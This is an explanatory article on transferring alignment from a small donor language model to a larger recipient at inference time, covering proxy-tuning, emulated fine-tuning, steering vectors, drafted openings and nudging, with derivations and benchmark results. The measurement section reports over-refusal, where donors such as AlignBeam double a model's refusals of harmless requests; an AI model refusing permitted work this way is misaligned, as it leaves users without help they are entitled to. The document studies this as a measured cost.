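# Transferring alignment from one language model to another at inference time

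## What does it mean to transfer alignment at inference time?

Inference-time alignment transfer is a group of methods for using one language model, the donor, to change how another, the recipient, behaves without retraining the recipient. The donor already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, which the recipient does not do reliably. "Inference" means running a model after it has been trained.

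In this literature, alignment has a narrower meaning than it does elsewhere. It mostly means the behaviour that developers add to a model after its initial training: following instructions, being honest, and declining to help with harm. Most studies measure only part of this behaviour. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the word mainly for instruction-following, while *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies only harmlessness.

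### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and gives each one a number. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, so the same number can stand for different tokens in two models.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ for every prompt. The weights, usually billions of numbers set during training, determine what each layer computes and stay the same from prompt to prompt.

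From the last token's final vector the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If s(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)).

Suppose only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the last logit would change them to about 42%, 16% and 42%, so a modest addition can make an unlikely token one of the most likely.

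The model picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation. Each calculation uses all the text so far, including any the model didn't write.

### What post-training adds

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has had little or no training in answering requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The team first trained the base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In reinforcement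 learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used variant, the reward comes from human judgements of quality.

Alignment has a large effect on a model's behavior. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. On open-ended instructions, the base version had a win rate of 3.7% and the chat version 90.4%. When the prompt was a list of hateful statements, the base version continued it with toxic text 67.4% of the time and the chat version never did. The base version answered 9.6% of school arithmetic problems correctly and the chat version 51.8%.

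The base model already seems to have much of the knowledge behind the better answers. Fei and colleagues build on earlier work which found that post-training strongly changed Llama 2's word choices at only a small share of positions, many of them involving style. If a large recipient already has the knowledge, a small donor might be able to supply what it lacks.

### Why borrow alignment from another model?

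One motive is to save compute, since developers usually run post-training separately for every size of model in every family. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, another Allen Institute model, the RLHF stage alone took 11,776 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to Fei and colleagues. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, including about nine days of post-training. During those nine days, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Ettinger and colleagues later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, or roughly 113,000 chip-hours.

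Pretraining still cost far more, so the saving matters less to a laboratory that has just paid for pretraining than to someone who has downloaded a large base model. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) describes the trade-off that tuning a small model is affordable but its abilities are limited. A user who can query a model but cannot obtain its weights may have no way to tune it.

The other motive is that further training can weaken a model's alignment. Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a finished chat model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset containing nothing harmful. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass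 through the dataset, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

Later work confirmed the effect and found that it depends on the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned two small open models on two general instruction datasets, and compliance with harmful requests rose in every case. It rose much less when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the content of the data is the main cause. The largest test so far is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Of their 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models on harmless data, 84 raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage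 points. The increases usually came from general instruction data. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, except in one model.

The damage also doesn't always last. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) followed four small models through five passes over their training data. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and then declined, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended with about as many as they had at the start.

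Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, on each original chat model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models whose refusals had weakened more. A probe shows what information the activations contain, but the model may not use that information. The result is still encouraging for transfer, because a recipient that can distinguish harmful requests may only need a push towards refusing them.

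### Where can a donor act?

The steps of text generation suggest four places to intervene.

A donor can change the recipient's **output probabilities**. At each step, both models score the possible next tokens, and a program combines the scores before choosing a token. In proxy-tuning, the best-known version, Liu and colleagues take the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and those of its untuned counterpart, and add it to a large model's logits. This requires the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary, but not its weights, and all the models must share that vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) relax the shared-vocabulary requirement with AlignBeam, which converts the donor's most likely tokens to text and re-encodes them for the recipient.

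A donor can write some of the **text**. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, a small aligned model writes the first k tokens of the answer, and a large base model writes the rest. Fei and colleagues let the donor add a word wherever the base model is unsure what comes next. Text is easy to pass between models with different tokenizers.

A third place to intervene is the recipient's **activations**. Wang and colleagues feed harmful and harmless prompts to an aligned donor, average the activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other to get a steering vector. When the recipient's own activations indicate that a request is harmful, they add the donor's vector to those activations. This works directly only between closely related models. Unrelated models have hidden states with different dimensions and coordinate systems, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026)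 points out, so a direction from one is meaningless in the other without a map between them. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) fits such a map, layer by layer, to transfer a safety direction to a model from another family.

The last place is the **weights**. Subtracting a model's weights before tuning from its weights afterwards gives a task vector, which one can add to a related model before running it. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) makes the usual distinction that training-time alignment modifies a model's parameters, while inference-time alignment leaves them unchanged and steers generation. Adding a task vector modifies the recipient's parameters without training it, so the method avoids retraining but does not strictly happen at inference time. It belongs here because it meets the same need.

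| Where the donor acts | Access to the recipient | Shared vocabulary? | Shared architecture? | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Logits at each combined step; no weights | Yes, unless the method translates tokens | No | One or more extra models run alongside the recipient |
| Text | Ability to continue a given text; some methods also need token probabilities | No | No | The donor runs for part of the answer |
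| Activations | Reading and changing hidden states, which in practice means having the weights | Not for a fixed direction; copying activations token by token needs matching tokens | Matching dimensions and a common origin, or a fitted map | Small for a stored direction; a donor run per prompt for copied activations |
| Weights | Full weights | In practice, yes | Yes, and normally a common starting model | One addition beforehand, then none |

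The extra computation varies widely, even between methods in the same row. Fei and colleagues report that their method takes about 15% longer to run than the base model alone, provided the software stores earlier computations. AlignBeam takes roughly twice the normal time in its fastest setting and five times in its default setting, which generates three candidate answers and has another model pick the safest.

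### How do these methods differ from prompts and filters?

Two more familiar tools also avoid retraining. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. A system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the user's message, acts before generation. It transfers no behaviour from another model and relies on the recipient's existing tendency to follow instructions.

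Models vary in how readily they obey a prompt. Wang and colleagues tested two safety prompts on a version of Llama 2 that they had tuned for finance. The prompts cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.4% to 25.0% and 21.3%, while the donor's steering vector cut it to zero. Chawla and colleagues gave a safety prompt to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals fell slightly, from 16.9% to 14.3%. The prompt probably failed because a base model has had no post-training to make it obey such instructions. Prompts with worked examples can do better. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which three examples and one system prompt brought base models close to fine-tuned ones.

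A filter is a separate classifier that checks the request or the finished answer and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. It doesn't change how the recipient writes, so it can block a bad answer but not improve it. In Chawla and colleagues' comparison, filters built on Meta's classifier Llama Guard blocked 98.2% of the requests in a standard harmful set, while AlignBeam refused 79.6%. The filters also blocked about 34.5% of a set of harmless but difficult requests, while AlignBeam refused 22.3%. An operator who cares only about stopping harm might reasonably prefer the filter.

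### How do researchers measure success?

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share that receive a harmful answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also produce nonsense. For the base Llama 3.1 8B, Chawla and colleagues found refusal phrases in 16.9% of answers, but the benchmarks' automatic judges rated 49.1% safe, largely because garbled text is harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the opposite error when one of their models learned to answer everything with a single letter and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe.

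A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest, a common benchmark, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Over-refusal can transfer along with the donor's caution. The base Llama 3.1 8B refused 11.0% of the difficult harmless requests just mentioned, and AlignBeam doubled that rate.

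Task accuracy shows whether the recipient keeps the skills that made it worth using. The medical model in Wang and colleagues' experiments scored 42.7% on exam questions both with and without the donor's vector.

Where a directly tuned version of the recipient exists, it sets a target. Liu and colleagues define the share of the gap closed as

(score with transfer − base score) / (directly tuned score − base score).

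By this measure, proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap across five tests for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 88% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Results varied widely between tests. For the larger model, the reported scores work out to about 97% on open-ended instructions but only 53% on arithmetic. On one test of truthfulness, the figure exceeds 100% because the proxy-tuned model scored higher than the directly tuned one.

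Small differences on any of these measures deserve caution. Fraser and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four passes over the data, one copy complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%.

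## How can the difference between two small models align a large one?

Proxy-tuning is a form of logit arithmetic, which adds and subtracts the logits of several models. If post-training would have changed a large base model's logits in much the same way as it changed a small model's, proxy-tuning should make the large model behave like an aligned one without post-training it.

### The proxy-tuning formula

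The method runs three models: a large base model (the recipient), a small aligned model (the donor) and the small base model from which developers made the donor. At each step a program computes

p = softmax(large base logits + small aligned logits − small base logits).

All three models then continue from the token chosen from this distribution.

The donor's logits reflect both its post-training and its knowledge of grammar and facts, which is usually poorer than the large model's. The small base model has much the same knowledge, so subtracting its logits should remove most of that knowledge's influence and leave the effect of post-training.

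*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models byte by byte, so they don't need a shared vocabulary. Even in the original method, the three models' prompts can differ slightly. Liu and colleagues gave the donor each question in its chat format, with special markers around the user's message, and gave the two base models plain text.

The formula comes from DExperts, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2021 to control attributes of text such as toxicity. DExperts adds the logits of an "expert" model and subtracts those of an "anti-expert". Regrouping the terms gives small aligned + (large base − small base), which starts from the donor and adds the benefit of a larger model's pretraining. The bracketed part resembles contrastive decoding, a 2023 method that improves a large model's text by subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from its own.

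### A worked example

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the answer can begin with only three tokens.

| First token | Large base logit | Small base logit | Small aligned logit | Offset | Combined logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 63% | 7% |
| "Sorry" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | +2.5 | 3.0 | 14% | 86% |
| "The" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 23% | 7% |

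The offset is the small aligned model's logit minus the small base model's logit. It raises "Sorry" by 4 points relative to "Sure", which overcomes the 1.5-point lead "Sure" had in the large model. If that lead had been larger than 4 points, "Sure" would have stayed ahead.

An operator can multiply the offset by a coefficient, α, to adjust its strength. With α = 0.5, "Sorry" reaches 51% and "Sure" falls only to 31%. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness rose steadily with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that too much guidance makes the model more likely to decline to answer. They use α = 1 in their main experiments.

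### Why the difference acts as a reward

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the same formula from reinforcement learning theory and called the method emulated fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually seeks a high reward while keeping the tuned model close to the one it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are, and is zero when they give every answer the same probability. Let x be a prompt, y a complete answer, p₀ the starting model and p any candidate for the tuned model. Training looks for the p that maximises

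E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀),

where r is the reward, E is the average over answers drawn from p, and β sets the size of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ q). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is p = q. The ideal tuned model therefore takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales.

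Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. The log-ratio of the tuned model to the untuned one therefore ranks those answers exactly as the reward does. Anyone with both models can compute this log-ratio without access to the original reward.

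Emulated fine-tuning takes this implied reward from a small pair and applies it to a large base model. β cancels out, leaving

large base probability × (small aligned probability / small base probability),

again rescaled to add up to 1. In logarithms, the multiplication and division become the addition and subtraction of proxy-tuning.

The derivation guarantees less than it may appear to, because any tuned model equals its base model multiplied by the ratio of the two, however its developers trained it. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, apply the method to chat models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The method's main assumption is that a reward recovered from small models suits a large one. This could fail if, for example, a small model learned during tuning to avoid technical questions that it answers badly. Its offset might then discourage a large model from answering questions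 it could handle.

Even a perfect reward may not be enough to align a model, because the optimally tuned model inherits the biases of its starting model, as *Alignment-Aware Decoding* shows. Suppose a good answer earns a reward 3 points higher than a bad one, with β = 1. Tuning then multiplies the good answer's relative odds by about 20. If the starting model produced the bad answer 100 times as often as the good one, the tuned model would still produce it about five times as often.

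### Why normalising at each token is only an approximation

The derivation assigns weights to complete answers. Computing Z(x) would require adding up the weights of every possible answer, which is impossible in practice, so both methods rescale the probabilities at each token instead. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation.

In a small example, the large model begins its answer with A or B with equal probability, and the small pair favors neither. After A, the large model gives a good token and a bad token probability 1/2 each, and the small pair multiplies the good token's probability by 9 and the bad token's by 1/9. After B, the small pair leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged.

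| Answer | Large base model | Weight from the small pair | Exact weighting | Token-by-token weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the good token | 25% | 9 | 81% | 49% |
| A, then the bad token | 25% | 1/9 | 1% | 1% |
| B | 50% | 1 | 18% | 50% |

Exact weighting chooses A 82% of the time, while token-by-token weighting chooses it only 50% of the time. Exact weighting accounts for what can follow A, where the average weight is about 4.6, compared with 1 after B. Token-by-token weighting uses only the small pair's scores for A and B themselves, which are neutral.

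The two methods would agree if the large model had the same probabilities as the small base model. If the small base model chose the bad token 90% of the time after A, the average weight would be 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, the same as after B. The error therefore comes from differences between the large and small base models, and those differences are the reason for using a large model.

The opposite case is more worrying for safety, because token-by-token weighting cannot steer away from a harmless-looking opening that tends to lead to harmful text. Suppose the large model produced the bad token 99% of the time after A. Exact weighting would cut the probability of A to 17%. Token-by-token weighting would still produce A half the time, and the bad token would follow in 55% of those cases.

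The effect also appears in real models. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They wanted completions likely under both prompts, so they multiplied the two sets of probabilities. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to generic phrases such as "a great guy" and too little to names such as Carl Sagan. They compared the scores of 200 completions with the completions' probabilities under a prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for whole-string weighting and 0.090 for token-by-token weighting. This experiment multiplies two distributions without dividing by a third, but the error has the same cause.

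Chan and colleagues correct for the token-by-token rescaling with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many partial answers in parallel and gives each a compensating weight. When the weights become too uneven, the program tends to drop low-weight answers and copy high-weight ones. The samples approach the exact distribution as the number of parallel answers grows, but each extra answer adds computation. Weak-to-strong search makes a different compromise by using the small pair's ratio to rank whole chunks of text.

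### How large can the error be?

Theory gives some guidance but no numerical guarantee for a particular set of models. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the same formula to models that use knowledge they should not yet have. If the true difference between the two large models is linear in the logits, some small pair and some value of α can reproduce the intended model perfectly. Otherwise the match is only approximate. The paper also tests a cruder alternative that bans the k tokens on which the small models differ most in the unwanted direction.

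*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that when a model optimises an imperfect reward, the loss relative to using the true reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with 1/β. This is probably because of the exponential in the formula for q. If the reward overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer's weight is about 7 times too large when β = 1 and about 55 times too large when β = 0.5. Increasing α in proxy-tuning has the same effect as lowering β, so stronger guidance also magnifies the small pair's mistakes. The paper proves that combining several reward models reduces the loss. The equivalent for proxy-tuning would be to use several small pairs, which would require running more models.

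*Transfer Q Star* (2024) looks ahead before choosing each token, by continuing several candidates and scoring the resulting text with a reward model. It derives an upper bound on how far its choices fall short of the best possible ones. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) timed a shortened version with ten candidates and 20 extra tokens for each. It took about 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with about 7 seconds for their own method, which combines next-token scores much as proxy-tuning does. The bound does not cover these faster methods, because they do not look ahead.

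### What did the first experiments find?

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model as the donor. All the models were already available, so the main experiment involved no training. These were the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Open-ended instructions (win rate) | School arithmetic | Toxic continuations | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers |
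|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 7B chat (donor alone) | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B base with proxy-tuning | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat (directly tuned) | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

Proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap at this size, but the donor's scores alone close about 76% of it by the same measure. Proxy-tuning still matched or beat the donor on every test, so the large model did contribute something, especially in arithmetic.

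Toxicity fell to zero, which is the clearest safety result. The test used lists of hateful statements about 14 demographic groups, with 200 examples for each group. A model can pass by changing the subject or objecting to the statements, so passing doesn't show that it would refuse, say, a request for help with a crime.

Proxy-tuning was weakest on arithmetic. Using a small donor trained on arithmetic problems raised the large model's score to 53.9%, but training the large model directly on the same problems raised it to 67.9%. On trivia questions, proxy-tuning with a specialised donor scored 62.7%, almost the same as the directly trained model's 63.1%. A small pair may be better at helping a large model use what it knows than at passing on skills that take a large model to learn.

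Token-level measurements partly support this. When the proxy-tuned 13-billion-parameter model did arithmetic, the method raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations and 0.056 on the right, so it influenced how the model set up a calculation more than the result. On TruthfulQA, many of the words it promoted most were stylistic, as in "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

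A small tuned model sometimes performs better alone than when it is used to proxy-tune a larger one. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model as the donor, proxy-tuning greatly improved the coding scores of the 13-billion-parameter base model, but the donor alone did better in three of four comparisons across two sizes of base model. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a donor has specialised in a domain.

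Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to ask which abilities improve with more pretraining and which with tuning at a larger scale. They compared four systems in each of the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families:

- the small tuned model
- the large tuned model
- a large base model with a small pair's offset ("up-scaling")
- a small base model with a large pair's offset ("down-scaling")

The researchers used 256 prompts from each of two sources, one of everyday conversations and one of harder factual questions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large one. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. This supports the view that much factual knowledge comes from pretraining, while tuning at a larger scale makes a model better at satisfying a request.

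The factual scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error in only 61% of the 100 answers checked. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

They also tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which matters more directly for safety. They trained one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed the two implied rewards in varying proportions. This let them adjust the balance at inference time, without retraining. Applying the mixture to the 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off than applying it to the 7-billion-parameter one.

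### Does it work with newer models?

Xu and colleagues' method, GenARM, replaces the small pair with a single small reward model. They train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and define an answer's reward as the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. They prove that every reward function has an equivalent in this form. However, the proof concerns complete answers, while GenARM still normalises at each token.

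The main test of scale used Tulu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter reward model guided recipients of three sizes on open-ended instructions. This guidance outperformed direct preference optimisation with the 7-billion-parameter recipient, nearly matched it with the 13-billion one, and closed a little over 70% of the gap to it with the 70-billion one. An older method that applied an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers often produced gibberish as the text grew longer, because its reward model was trained only on complete answers.

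*Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses emulated fine-tuning as a baseline for four newer Llama and Qwen models on six preference datasets. In all 24 combinations, emulated fine-tuning scored higher on average than greedy decoding from a model tuned with direct preference optimisation. A separate reward model scored how well the answers matched human preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

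Much of the other recent work transfers reasoning. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, first checked how much reinforcement learning changes a model's word choices. They fed a reasoning-trained Qwen2.5 model's solutions to mathematics problems to the base model, one token at a time. The base model's top choice matched the next token at more than 95% of positions. The exceptions often marked a change of approach or a check of earlier work. Chat tuning seems to change more word choices. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, proxy-tuning changed the top choice at 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test.

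Ouyang and colleagues then transferred the difference between small models before and after reinforcement learning to larger base models. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 68.6% on its own. It scored 73.7%, 79.0% and 80.7% with small models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters as donors, and 81.3% when trained directly. The smallest donor was at a disadvantage because it was trained with a different prompt format.

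A large gap in ability between donor and recipient can also weaken the transfer. On five of six tests, the 7-billion-parameter donor recovered a larger share of the possible gain for a 14-billion-parameter recipient than for the 32-billion one. The method also worked in the Llama 3.1 family, where an 8-billion-parameter donor raised the 70-billion-parameter base model's score on school arithmetic from 56.1% to 82.2%.

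Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tried a much smaller donor, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The donor had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, to write long chains of reasoning. The recipient's average score on six tests of mathematics, science and coding rose from about 35% to 43%. The gain closed 45% of the gap to a version fully tuned on 1,000 examples and 30% of the gap to one tuned on 800,000. The recipient also used many more words associated with checking and revising its work. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same idea to models that process images as well as text.

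Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the mismatch between donor and recipient by training the donor further on problems that only one of the two models had solved. This was meant to teach the donor to correct the recipient's mistakes without changing its correct answers. The combined system's mathematics scores rose by a further 3.7% in relative terms, but its coding didn't improve, probably because the extra training used only mathematics problems. The result suggests that a small model's implied reward does not automatically suit a large model, and that adapting it may require new data for each domain.

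### What does it cost to run three models?

The extra computation depends on the size of the small pair relative to the recipient. Two 7-billion-parameter models add 20% to the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter recipient, but more than double those of a 13-billion one. Liu and colleagues measured running times about 1.5 times as long for the larger recipient and 2.4 times as long for the smaller one. Most of the delay came from running the models one after another. A trial version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as a directly tuned model, but used three chips instead of one.

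The very small donor in Zhang and colleagues' experiment raised the total from 32 to 35 billion parameters and cut the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second. Ouyang and colleagues' best donor needs much more memory, because running two 14-billion-parameter models beside a 32-billion one nearly doubles the number of parameters.

Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost speed. The donor drafts a block of tokens on its own. The two base models then process the block at once, and the program keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from what the full formula would have produced. When Mitchell and colleagues used this method with a 7-billion-parameter donor and a 70-billion-parameter recipient, the speed on factual questions rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second, with identical output. The gain is large because the donor alone usually produces the same token as the combined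 system.

Applying proxy-tuning only where it matters most could also save time. It changes the most tokens near the start of an answer, but Liu and colleagues found that applying it to only the first few tokens had limited effect, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

With commercial models, limited access can be a bigger obstacle than computation. Liu and colleagues also tried to update GPT-3.5 with a small Llama model trained on recent news articles. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they could test only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. Accuracy on questions about recent events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

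## Can a small aligned model guide a large one by writing part of its answer?

A donor can also guide the recipient through text, without access to all of the recipient's logits. In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the donor writes the opening of the answer, and in nudging, it inserts words during generation. In weak-to-strong search, the recipient writes the whole answer, and a pair of small models is used to choose between its drafts.

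### Writing the opening

*Well Begun is Half Done* introduced Weak-to-Strong Decoding in 2025, based on the theory that a base model can write a good answer once something else has started it. The researchers took more than 700 prompts with well-aligned answers and kept the first 100 tokens of each answer. They had large base models write nine other openings for each prompt, then ranked all ten. The aligned openings strongly affected the quality of the full answer, as scored by a reward model, but the base models gave them only middling probabilities. As the researchers gave the base models more of each good answer, the rest became easier for the models to predict, with the largest improvement at the beginning.

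The method has four steps:

1. The donor drafts an answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. The recipient reads the draft and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. A program averages these probabilities over each run of six tokens and finds the first run whose average reaches 0.8.
4. The program discards the draft after that run, and the recipient writes the rest.

The average is a geometric mean. If p(i) is the recipient's probability for token i of the draft, the switch comes at the first k for which

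[p(k−5) × p(k−4) × … × p(k)]^(1/6) ≥ 0.8.

Averaging prevents one easy token, such as the second half of a word, from triggering the switch. It also makes the rule strict, because a single token with a probability below about 0.26 (0.8⁶) rules out a run even if the other five have a probability of 1. In a sample of 100 answers by Llama 3 70B, 57% of the switches came inside a detailed answer, such as a structured list, and 33% came earlier, during the analysis of the question. The recipient seems to take over once the style of the answer is clear.

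The donor, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with direct preference optimisation on about 31,000 general prompts. The researchers tested it with three large base models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, alongside a prompt containing worked examples of good answers.

| Test | Base model alone | With worked examples | With a drafted opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (win rate against reference answers) | 47.7% | 81.7% | 98.5% |
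| Helpfulness (win rate against reference answers) | 67.9% | 86.6% | 95.7% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers | 45.9% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate adjusted for length) | 2.5% | 9.8% | 23.7% |

The harmlessness score comes from a reward model choosing the better of two answers, so it is not a refusal rate. That test limited answers to 512 tokens, the same limit as the draft, so the donor may have written many of them in full. Stricter switching rules, which leave more of the writing to the donor, greatly improved scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the donor's text. The recipient still contributes, since the same donor produced larger gains with larger models in the Gemma 2 family.

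Tuning Pilot-3B lowered its scores in mathematics and coding, a side effect known as the alignment tax. The large models' scores did not fall when they were given drafted openings. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 82.3% to 82.5% on school arithmetic and from 51.8% to 53.1% on coding. Gemma 2 27B rose from 82.6% to 85.5% on arithmetic and from 62.8% to 65.9% on coding. The coding test has only 164 problems, so the coding gains amount to two and five problems.

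On arithmetic problems, the recipient usually takes over the answer early, which protects its skills but limits how much a better donor can help. Pilot-3B alone solved 77.3% of the problems, but when it wrote the openings of Gemma 2 2B's answers, Gemma's score rose only from 33.6% to 39.1%.

### Inserting words where the recipient is unsure

In nudging, the recipient writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. The donor then supplies a word, and the recipient continues. Fei and colleagues designed the method mainly to make base models follow instructions.

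The researchers first checked whether a base model's uncertainty shows where post-training would change its words. Aligned models answered 200 questions from each of three datasets, and the researchers compared every token with the corresponding base model's predictions. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's token was not among the base model's top three. An uncertainty threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of these positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

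A small donor's tokens also have to be close to what a large aligned model would have written. For Llama 2, the large chat model's top-ranked token was among the small chat model's top three at 65% to 83% of alignment-related positions, depending on the dataset. For the OLMo family, the range was only 38% to 47%.

Whenever the recipient falls below the threshold, the donor writes 16 tokens ahead. If the donor finishes the answer within those tokens, the program adds the whole passage and stops. Otherwise the program keeps only the first word. Whole words work better than tokens because the recipient can extend a fragment into a different word. Llama 2 tended to turn the donor's "Sure" into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

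The main experiments used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.4 and averaged the scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Recipient and donor | Recipient alone | Donor alone | Nudged recipient | Directly tuned recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 7B chat | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 2B instruct | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B, 1B instruct | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

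In each family, the combination beat both of its parts. The nudged Llama 2's narrow lead over the tuned version depends on one puzzle, where the model must work out which side of a coin faces up after several people have or have not flipped it. The tuned version tended to answer that the chance was 50%, and scored 38.3% against the nudged model's 57.4%. Without this puzzle, the tuned version would lead by 58.6 to 57.9.

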